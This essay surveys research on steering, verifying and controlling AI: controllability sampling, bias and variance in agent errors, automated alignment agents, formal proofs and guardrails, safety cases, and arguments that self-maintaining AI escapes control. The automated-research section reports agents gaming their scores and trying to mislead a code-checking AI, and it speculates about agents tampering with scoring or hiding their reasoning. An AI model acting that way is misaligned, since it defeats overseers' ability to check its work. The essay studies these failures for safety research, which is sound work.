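AxBench measures whether a developer can add something to a model's answer when nobody is trying to prevent it. Keeping something out is a different task, especially when a user is trying to get it in. Prompting might do worse at this, because the user can also write instructions that contradict the developer's.

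### Which outputs can a user reach?

Even a good instruction fails if the model can't produce the result. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from control theory to describe this. An output is *reachable* from a given starting point if at least one input the user is allowed to give will produce it. It is *controllable* if it is reachable from every starting point or, in a weaker version, from most of them.

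In one example, a conversation can begin in four ways, with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or nothing. The user then asks for a sentence of a particular length, from one to ten words. If the user can get a five-word sentence after three of the four openings, that length is controllable from 75 per cent of them.

A reachable output may still be hard to get. Suppose the model writes five words when asked for seven, and seven when asked for nine. A seven-word sentence is then reachable, but only for a user who knows to ask for nine. Cheng and colleagues therefore also measure calibration, or how closely the output matches the request.

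They estimate what is reachable by trying random inputs. Suppose there are ten possible outputs, and a tester wants to find every one that occurs at least 5 per cent of the time. The chance of missing a particular one in *m* tries is at most 0.95^*m*, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 10 × 0.95^*m*. That falls below 5 per cent after 104 tries. In general, for *N* possible outputs, a minimum frequency *p* and an acceptable chance of error δ, the tester needs

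*m* ≥ max(*N*, log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*))

The formula requires no knowledge of how the model works.

Cheng and colleagues used this method to test whether people could control how formal a story was, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model the story's score and whether it was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of three small models was fully controllable within five rounds. With five examples at the start, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B was not.

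The feedback often made the models overshoot. A model that had been too formal became too casual, even though it had both the target and its last score.

Larger models did better, but with a single request and no examples, even a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 missed the target by about 0.25 on average. Picking scores at random would miss by 0.33. Image generators also made errors on simple requests. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best generator was typically wrong by three or four.

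These were small models, and Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the inputs and starting points they sampled. Gemma3-4B followed requests for sentences of a given length almost perfectly, so a poor result on formality is weak evidence about other tasks.

A company also needs some outputs to be impossible, such as a payment to a fraudster. Like a clean test record, sampling is a weak guarantee of this, because a rare output may take millions of tries to appear and a fraudster doesn't choose inputs at random.

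### Wrong goals and hot messes

When steering fails, the remedy depends on whether the model keeps making the same mistake. Suppose two agents each process copies of the same $1,000 invoice. The first always pays $1,100. The second pays $900 half the time and $1,100 the other half. Both are wrong by $100 every time, but only the first always errs in the same direction.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of failure with a standard formula from statistics:

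error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual results from that average. The first agent has a bias of 100 and no variance, while the second has no bias and a variance of 10,000, so both have a mean squared error of 10,000. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

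A developer can correct the first agent by retraining it, because it always errs in the same direction. She may do better with the second by asking it many times and averaging the amounts, which should come out close to $1,000. Where an answer is either right or wrong, she can take a majority vote instead. If an agent is right 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 94 per cent of the time. Neither method helps with an agent that is wrong in the same way every time.

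Hägele and colleagues gave science questions, software repair tasks and questions about AI safety to Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (inconsistency between attempts). This was also true when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, so it can't be explained only by hard questions taking longer. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones.

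Larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. Incoherence is variance's share of the total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 5 and variance from 40 to 15, the total error drops from 100 to 20, but incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent.

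Pope was right, at least in this experiment, that larger models fail less. But their remaining failures on hard tasks may be more difficult to correct because they have less of a pattern. Voting helps much less when an agent takes a long series of actions than when a model answers a question, because it's usually impossible to undo the first attempt and run it again. A company could still have five copies of its agent vote on whether to pay an invoice before any of them pays it.

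Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Their data only partly support this. They chose tasks with clear right answers, and they acknowledge that bias, or consistent error, could come to dominate where developers train a model towards the wrong target. OpenAI's boat made this kind of consistent error when it circled for points instead of racing.

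Bias and variance are also imperfect signs of whether a model has a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is biased, but it isn't pursuing anything. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a clear goal, even though his behavior has high variance. Emergent misalignment is hard to classify as either bias or variance, because the bad answers share a theme but appear on only some questions.

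### Can AI make the corrections?

Retraining a model to remove a fault used to require a person to think of a method, run it and check for side effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and reward hacking.

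Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents could see one another's results and build on them.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one a new method closed, on three to five tests. For example, a method that raised the share of honest answers from 60 to 80 per cent closed half the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

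For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and reduced the bad behaviour in almost all of the open-ended conversations that an auditing program held with the models. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. A developer who wants an honest model therefore has to test honesty in several ways, because a model optimised for one honesty test may improve only on that test.

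The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly due to luck.

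Another experiment was closer to how AI companies work. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model better at recognising tests or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

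This is good evidence for Belrose and Pope's view, because a weaker model steered a stronger one quickly and cheaply. But the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is a serious gap because narrow training can change a model a great deal.

The agents themselves sometimes broke the rules. The researchers had forbidden them to use test data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a second AI checked their code before each run. Afterwards, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that checked its code. Some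 attempts fell into more than one group.

The researchers excluded these attempts to cheat from their reported results. The safeguards worked, although the 2.4 per cent figure counts only the cheating the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or hide its reasoning, so the researchers want future work to test stronger safeguards.

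Automated research could also go wrong even when every agent is honest. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that much alignment research has no score to show whether it worked. Agents could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, with a systematic error that neither they nor the people checking their work can spot. The developer would then release a misaligned model, confident that it was safe.

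Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind. They chose failures that existing tests could measure, and an agent can't improve a score that nobody has defined. They suggest training a model to predict still-unknown failures in the next generation of AI from the failures of earlier ones, but they have not yet tried it.

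## Can an AI system be proved safe?

Steering and testing can make an AI system's failures rarer, but they can't rule them out. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose that people run a powerful AI only if they have a mathematical proof that it meets their requirements. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

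Their plan relies on the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. MetaMath is a large library of formal mathematics, and a program of 300 lines can check any proof in it. People could therefore use a proof written by an AI they don't trust, in four steps:

1. People write the specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI writes a program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification.
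3. A small checker, which no AI was allowed to write, checks the proof.
4. Secure hardware runs the program only if the proof is valid.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the same rule for drones, laboratory machines and the chips that run AI. Every major chip manufacturer would have to cooperate, and older chips would still run any code.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that powerful AI can be controlled only if it is proved safe, and supports this with a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. The theorem implies that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a clever enough adversary may find. But a proof may exist even if nobody has found one. A system may be safe even though the shortest proof is too long for any computer to store. An adversary also has to find the flaw, which may be just as hard as finding a proof.

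Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the programs that come with proofs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy. They value networks for learning so well, but think that once a network has learned a good method, ordinary code could carry it out just as efficiently. They propose having an AI translate the network into code that people can verify. Nobody can do this for a language model yet. The best circuits that researchers have extracted do only small tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code.

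### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, gives a more flexible version of the idea. A safety guarantee requires a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. It also requires a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

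The proposal ranks the ways of providing each component by how much safety they would offer if they worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Weakest level | An intermediate level | Strongest levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None | 3: A model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited | 4: A model proved to be consistent with the laws of physics; 5: No model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world |
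| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: Hand-written rules for a few properties | 7: Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | None | 4: An automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: A proven limit on the chance of failure; 10: A proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues say a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, testers can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour they haven't yet covered.

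They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because bridge engineers calculate the loads they expect and add a safety margin rather than prove that no ship will ever hit a pillar.

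### A machine that refuses to make a virus

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence of letters that a customer orders. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that terrorists could have an AI design a virus and then pay a laboratory to make it. Dalrymple and colleagues think one of the easier goals is a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

Suppose a company has a list of dangerous sequences. Its specification forbids the machine from making any DNA that contains a 50-letter stretch from the list. In the world model, the machine attaches only the letters its software sends, in the order it sends them. The verifier checks a proof that the software compares every 50-letter stretch of the requested DNA with the list before it sends the first letter.

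An order of 1,000 letters has only 951 such stretches, so the comparison is quick. The proof covers all of the roughly 10^602 possible orders of that length, which are far too many to test individually.

But a customer could order pieces of 49 letters and join them at home. Another could order a new virus that isn't on the list. To prevent this, the machine would have to judge whether a sequence it has never seen could make people ill. Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch such a machine, an AI that would accept a sequence only if it could verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a cautious limit. Its world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease.

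*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, dismisses proofs of this kind as far beyond the state of the art. The speaker says they would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists don't even know what much of human genetic material does. That seems right about new viruses, but it is no reason to reject the machine with a list, which would still stop anyone from ordering a known pathogen.

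### What it took to verify seL4

The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls which memory and devices other programs may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof shows, for example, that the kernel never crashes or reads past the end of a block of memory.

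The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, and took about two person-years to design and write. The proof has about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools.

The 2009 proof covered the C code. Klein's team assumed that the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware worked correctly, and that the compiler correctly translated the C code into processor instructions. For some processors, later work removed the assumption about the compiler. Researchers also proved that a program can't change data without permission.

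The effort seems to have worked. *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme on proofs and AI, reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Researchers have found ways around proofs of this kind, however. In 2014 they described Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits change in the row next to it. Proofs about code normally assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Meltdown, published in 2018, exploits the way processors run instructions ahead of time. The processor briefly fetches data that a program isn't allowed to see, then discards it. But the fetch affects how quickly the processor can later read certain parts of memory, and the program can work out the secret data by timing those reads. The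 developers of seL4 had to change the kernel for the affected Intel processors, even though their proof contained no mistake.

These attacks are much harder than exploiting an ordinary bug, so a proof that leaves only such attacks is still very valuable. But seL4 was an unusually good candidate for a proof, because its designers kept it small and programmers largely agree on what a kernel should do.

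### What people can prove about a neural network

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks, began in 2020. One of its standard tests uses 45 small networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 neurons in its inner layers. A typical property to verify is that the network never reports the way as clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The competition also includes much larger networks that classify images. A typical property for these is that the network's answer for a particular picture stays the same if every pixel changes slightly.

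A tiny network shows how such a proof works and why it becomes computationally intensive. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2*x*, another computes *x*, and the output is the first minus the second. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

A simple verifier calculates the range of each neuron separately. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the verifier calculates a maximum output of 2 − 0 = 2. The output actually equals *x* and never exceeds 1, but the proof fails because the calculation doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same input.

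The verifier can split the input range in half and try again. If *x* is at most 0.5, the output is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If *x* is at least 0.5, the output is at most 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Both bounds are low enough for the proof to succeed.

A single split gave two cases for one input, but splitting each range in half for 100 inputs would give 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. With well-chosen splits, modern verifiers need far fewer cases, but the number can still grow very quickly with the size of the network, and large language models have billions of weights or more.

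Besides size, another problem is specifying the conditions to check. A verifier can examine "another aircraft is straight ahead" because it describes a range of numbers, but nobody can write down such a range for "this email comes from a fraudster".

One way to avoid examining the whole network is to train a second one, which Ammann calls a neural certificate, to help with the proof. For example, if a neural network flies a drone, the certificate assigns a number to every possible situation. If the number is below 1 at the start, at least 1 in every crash, and never rises from one moment to the next, the drone can't crash. The verifier only has to check these conditions, without following every possible flight. But it needs a model of the drone and the wind to determine which situations can follow which, and a gust that the model doesn't cover can still bring the drone down.

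### A proof about a model

In October 1960, an American radar station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising moon. Brian Cantwell Smith used this case in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) to explain what proofs about programs leave out.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification. The specification relies on a model of the world, and every model omits something. The designers of the warning system, for example, had omitted the moon. A proof can't show that the model fits the world, because the world isn't a mathematical object. But the computer acts in the world, including the parts the model omits.

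Critics of guaranteed safe AI have extended Smith's argument. A kernel interacts mostly with a chip that engineers designed, while a medical AI also has to deal with the human body, for which nobody has a complete set of rules. Even with all the rules, the AI would need measurements of a patient's cells that no doctor can take. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that a particular machine matches that design, so someone has to inspect the machine.

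The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), warns that a proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This is the least worrying of these objections, because a revision of quantum gravity, for example, is unlikely to affect a payment limit. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

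They also reply that any method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good point, because written assumptions are easier to check. But the assumption that only missiles look like missiles on radar would still have been false if someone had written it down.

Another of their replies is less convincing. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans against us, the world must be predictable enough for an accurate model. But an AI could be confident that one plan would work without being able to predict all its effects, while a proof of safety has to cover everything the AI might do.

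### Cautious models, narrow tasks and monitors

A world model can list everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the verifier can check that the guarantee holds in each case. For example, a proof that no payment above $10,000 leaves the company without two approvals can allow for a clerk who presses any button at any time. But if the model allows too many possibilities, we can't prove anything useful. We can't prove that a self-driving car will avoid a collision if every other driver might swerve into it at any moment.

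Restricting the task helps because the model has less to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. A verifier can use the rules to check that each move is legal without analyzing why the program chose it. Much office work is less clearly defined than chess, but a company can still separate the tasks that have clear rules from those that don't.

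Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. Suppose the proof for a self-driving car assumes a dry road. A monitor can hand control to a backup system when it starts to snow. Switching off the main system with nothing to replace it would be dangerous, so the backup needs its own, weaker guarantee, such as that it will slow down and stop safely on ice. This works only for violations of the proof's assumptions that the monitor can detect in time, and a monitor that checks for snow won't detect a moved road sign.

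Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For an accounts agent with ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 99 per cent over 100 entries but 37 per cent over 10,000. They therefore suggest letting an AI run for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This helps if the new check uses fresh information about the world, but not if it repeats the same proof with the same faulty model.

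### Scientist AI and a limit on the probability of harm

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants an AI to estimate how likely its world model is to be wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world rather than pursue goals in it. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the risk of harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the risk was low enough.

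An estimate based on the average of several theories can be dangerously reassuring. Suppose a supplier asks an accounts agent to use new bank details, and there are two theories:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is genuine | 95% | 0.1% | 0.00095 |
| A fraudster sent it | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 4.6 per cent. If the company accepts risks of up to 5 per cent, the agent makes the payment.

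*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more cautious rule. The guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm if that theory is true, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Here it picks the fraudster theory, puts the risk at 90 per cent and blocks the payment.

They prove that after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this cautious estimate. The proof has demanding assumptions. The true theory must be among the candidates and start with a probability above zero, and the observations must be independent samples from a world that doesn't change. The theorem also doesn't give the number of observations needed.

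The guardrail uses a different rule when the world changes or when the agent's own actions affect what it sees. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their probabilities. It retains each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total up to and including that theory, then uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories retained. Suppose the probabilities are 60, 30, 6 and 4 per cent, and α is 0.1. The guardrail retains the first theory, and also the second, because 30 is a third of 90. It drops the third, because 6 is less than a tenth of 96, and the fourth, because 4 is less than a tenth of 100.

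If α is smaller than δ times the starting probability of the true theory, this estimate has a probability of at least 1 − δ of being high enough at every step. With a million equally likely theories, 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below 0.00000005. The guardrail then keeps almost every theory that isn't absurd, and one of them may well predict a disaster.

Bengio and colleagues found this problem in a simple game. An agent chose among ten actions and received a random reward each time, but the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. There were 1,024 possible rules for how the rewards depended on the actions, and the agent had up to 25 turns to learn which was true. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

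With a small α, the guardrail prevented most explosions by forbidding almost everything, so the agent earned little. With a large α, the agent often blew up. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem provides a guarantee that using the average risk can't, but in this game the guarantee took away most of the agent's usefulness.

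Even when the guardrail was given the true rule, the agent often blew up if the guardrail allowed a 10 per cent risk per turn, because those risks add up over 25 turns.

Two further difficulties matter more outside a game. The guarantee applies only if the true theory is among the candidates, and the true theory of the real world is too complicated for anyone to write down. The guardrail would also use a neural network to estimate the probabilities, since nobody could calculate them exactly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

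### When machines write the proofs

If a proof takes 20 person-years for a program of under 10,000 lines, few companies will pay for one. AI may reduce this work. Tegmark and Omohundro report that in 2020 an OpenAI system could prove 56.5 per cent of the theorems in MetaMath, and that in 2022 a Meta system could prove 82.6 per cent. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has since solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a computer checked its proofs.

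Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying to use this progress in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to have AI do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

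The plan has changed. ARIA dropped a project to train specialised AI for the programme and moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple, who led the programme at the time, told ARIA (2025) that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. Nine British teams had begun work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), but ARIA cancelled the planned second phase. Ammann writes that countries are now less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time.

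By late 2026 the main application was cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. The projects include work on code that runs on millions of Android devices and on the containment of AI agents. ARIA also invited applications from teams that would attack the verified systems, a sensible step given the Rowhammer and Meltdown attacks.

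This change makes the programme more likely to succeed but also narrower. Most of the new projects would prove things about software that people use, not about the AI that helps to write it. Better software would make it harder for an AI to break into a bank, but the bank still wouldn't know whether its own AI agent gives customers good advice. The FAR.AI talk similarly welcomes verified software but argues that it can't replace other work on AI safety.

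Mistakes in the specification also matter more when proofs are easier to produce. Suppose a company asks an AI for a payment program and a proof that it never pays an account missing from the supplier register. The AI could write a program that never pays anyone, and the proof would be valid. The company then adds that the program must pay every approved invoice on time. Now the AI could write a program that approves no invoices. The proof checker will accept both programs, so a person has to notice that they are useless.

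Ammann expects that as AI writes more proofs, people will have to place most of their trust in specifications and assumptions. Her programme therefore also funds tools that search for odd cases and hidden assumptions, and that help people say what they want. A buyer who receives a proof from another company also needs a reason to believe that it applies to the system being sold, and not to an earlier version.

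AI can also help write the specification, but then the company again has to trust the AI's work, because no program can check whether a specification matches what the company meant.

### Safety cases

A developer who can prove only part of what matters still has to decide whether to release a system. In industries where accidents can kill many people, engineers often write a safety case for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers of the most advanced AI to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

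For the accounts agent, a company might claim that no single fraud will cost it more than $30,000. The argument could go like this:

- The payment software sends at most $10,000 a day to new bank details. The company has a proof of this.
- Staff notice a fraudulent payment within three days and stop any more. In a trial, they caught all 60 false payments that a tester had planted.
- A fraudster can therefore take at most three days' payments, or $30,000.

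The proof is the strongest part of this argument. The trial is weaker, because catching 60 out of 60 shows with 95 per cent confidence only that staff miss fewer than about one in 20. It is weaker still if the staff knew they were being tested. So the company would gain more from another, unannounced trial than from a second proof about the software.

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to include numbers wherever possible, so that regulators can compare them with the level of risk society accepts. They point out that a regulator can then challenge each assumption. Producing such numbers is harder for the most advanced AI than for a payment system, because nobody has good figures for how often such an AI will deceive its developers.

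The developer who writes a safety case usually also wants to sell the system. A regulator can't have a computer check the safety case, as it could with a formal proof. To find what the safety case leaves out, the regulator needs reviewers who understand the system about as well as the developer does and who don't lose money if the system is rejected.

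## Can control last as AI systems learn, spread and interact?

A safety case describes a system as it is when the case is written. Five years later, an accounts agent with a long memory will have dealt with thousands of suppliers, and it may treat a disputed invoice quite differently from the agent the regulator approved. In a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Westover, Khandelwal and others suggest that enough changes of this kind can make an AI misaligned, though they won't always do so. This could happen even if developers select every change for alignment, because their measures of alignment are unreliable.

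A company can restore the tested version of its agent every few months, but the agent then forgets what it has learned about the suppliers. Forrest Landry, Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo have written about AI that has spread too far for anyone to reset. Landry argues that such AI will eventually make the Earth unlivable for humans, whatever goals it starts with, and Ellen and Petillo have tried to explain the argument to other AI safety researchers.

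### Machines that maintain themselves

Ellen's argument in *Limits to Control* is about "fully autonomous AI", meaning any assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning new functions from its surroundings and maintains itself without humans or other living things. "Long term" means forever in theory and hundreds of years in practice. "Safety" means only that the AI leaves conditions on Earth within the range humans need to survive, so an AI that imprisoned everyone but kept them healthy would count as safe.

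No AI today is autonomous in this sense. An accounts agent depends on people who mine the metals for its chips, build the data centres and keep the power on. The argument is about a world where machines do all this themselves.

Those machines would have to keep changing, because parts wear out and new situations require new software. For example, the program running one chip factory might have a fault that makes it order slightly too many spare parts. If that factory then broke down less often than the others, they might copy its program, including the fault. Every factory would then use more resources, even though nobody gave the program that goal. Over centuries, many small changes like this could turn the whole system towards growth.

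Growth is dangerous because machines and living things need different conditions. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, points out that making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to humans. The machines gradually converge on the needs of their substrate, the material they are made of, in a process Landry and Ellen call "substrate-needs convergence".

AI researchers more often worry that an AI will plan to acquire resources because resources help with almost any goal, but Landry's argument doesn't require such a plan. Petillo compares the process Landry describes to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most abnormal cells but a few escape and kill the body.

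Petillo sets out the argument in nine steps, which come down to these:

1. Fully autonomous AI has to keep changing its own parts.
2. No system can sense, model and correct all the effects its parts have on the world.
3. Some changes will therefore make parts more likely to last, grow or spread in ways that nobody intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts.
5. Stopping this process would take more control than any system can have.
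6. Machines need conditions that are deadly to living things, and they will outcompete living things.
7. In the long term, the AI therefore destroys all biological life.

Petillo wants to show only that this is plausible, and doesn't say whether he believes it. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to a series of essays on the argument, reports the much stronger claim that nobody can make such a system compatible with biological life, even in principle, so the only way to be safe from it would be not to build it. Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years.

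### Which premises are in doubt?

The first two premises are hard to deny, and the fourth follows if the third is true. The sixth is less convincing than it looks. Chip factories keep their dangerous chemicals indoors, and most computers work well in cool, dry air that people also find comfortable. A machine that can survive extreme heat doesn't necessarily need it. But machines that kept multiplying might still take the land we need for food, so a weaker version of the premise would be enough for the argument.

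Most of the dispute is about the fifth premise. Petillo writes that proving it is beyond the scope of his essay, but reports that some researchers claim to have a proof of the whole argument. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, one of the argument's defenders asked whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar formal language, and added that people need long conversations to understand the reasoning. That may explain why few researchers accept the argument, but it isn't a reason to accept it. Ellen's own definition of verifying an argument includes checking that its premises are sound, and nobody outside the group can yet check the fifth.

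The group has reasons for its view. In 2022 Ellen listed 14 limits on what anyone can detect and correct inside an AI. According to the list, monitoring the effects of a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself contains, corrections always come after a delay, and sensors miss very small effects, some of which grow.

The point about monitoring is true only if the monitor has to track every effect. A smoke alarm is far simpler than a house fire, and it works because it only has to detect smoke. Since Ellen defines safety by the conditions humans need, a controller could monitor the air, water and temperature without tracking every circuit. Ellen has replied that temperature and pressure are easy to measure, but that the machines would also change innumerable other conditions.

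People faced a similar problem with CFCs, chemicals that companies used in refrigerators from the 1930s because they seemed harmless. Decades later, scientists discovered that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, and in 1987 governments agreed to start phasing them out. People noticed the damage in time and corrected it, though nobody had foreseen the effect or followed the individual molecules.

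Petillo could reply that governments acted because humans can't live without the ozone layer. He argues that people's dependence on nature restrains them, and that AI would have no such restraint. An AI that cared about human survival would also have a reason to protect the ozone layer, but only as long as it kept caring, so the question is still whether its goals can last.

### When does imperfect control fail?

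A reader in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objected that small errors don't have to add up to a large failure. Engineers run machines well below their limits and install backups, so that errors cancel out. A more intelligent system should be even better at this.

One reply used Boeing as an example. The company and its regulator had many safety procedures, and two earlier crashes of its Max aircraft had given them strong reason to be careful. In 2024 a panel covering an unused door still came off a Max in flight. Nobody in the dispute denies that control sometimes fails, as it did here. But the case is also an example of recovery, because the plane landed with everyone alive and the regulator grounded similar aircraft until engineers had inspected them.

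Imperfect control can still be enough. Suppose 10 new harmful variants of a program appear every year, and each existing variant copies itself once a year. If inspectors remove 60 per cent of the existing variants and their copies each year, the total is 0.8 times last year's plus 10, and it levels off at 50. If they remove only 40 per cent, the total is 1.2 times last year's plus 10, and after 50 years there are more than 450,000 harmful variants.

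The inspectors miss many variants in both cases, but they lose control only in the second, where variants multiply faster than the inspectors remove them. Premise five therefore doesn't follow from control being incomplete.

Landry and Ellen's best answer is that selection makes the inspectors' job harder. A variant that the inspectors can't recognise doubles every year, so a single one becomes more than 1,000 in ten years and more than a million in 20. Ellen's list includes the problem that correcting the misalignments people can detect selects for the ones they can't. The inspectors must therefore learn to recognise new variants before these become too common to remove. Antivirus companies are always in this position, and they neither win nor lose completely. Proving premise five would require showing that the inspectors must eventually lose, whatever method they use.

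Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could test its safeguards by running 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each. If every simulation went well, the AI could be 95 per cent confident that its safeguards fail in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 simulated cases. But this result would give it no evidence about dangers that the simulation leaves out, which are the ones Landry is worried about.

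In June 2025 some of these researchers met for three days at the University of Louisville for Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*. The programme included a talk by Anders Sandberg, who asked about the theoretical limits to control, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" Thibaud Veron was to present toy models of how control behaves, which could help replace cancer analogies with numbers. Sandberg, Veron and Aybars Kocoglu were also writing a paper on the limits of control. In May 2026 the workshop's page still described that paper as forthcoming and listed no results.

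Ellen and Petillo published more essays in the months after the workshop, according to Ellen's list of work in the field, but so far the case for premise five consists of analogies and a list of difficulties.

### Copies that correct one another

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It argues that once AI can do everything a human can, people could build institutions that faithfully pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

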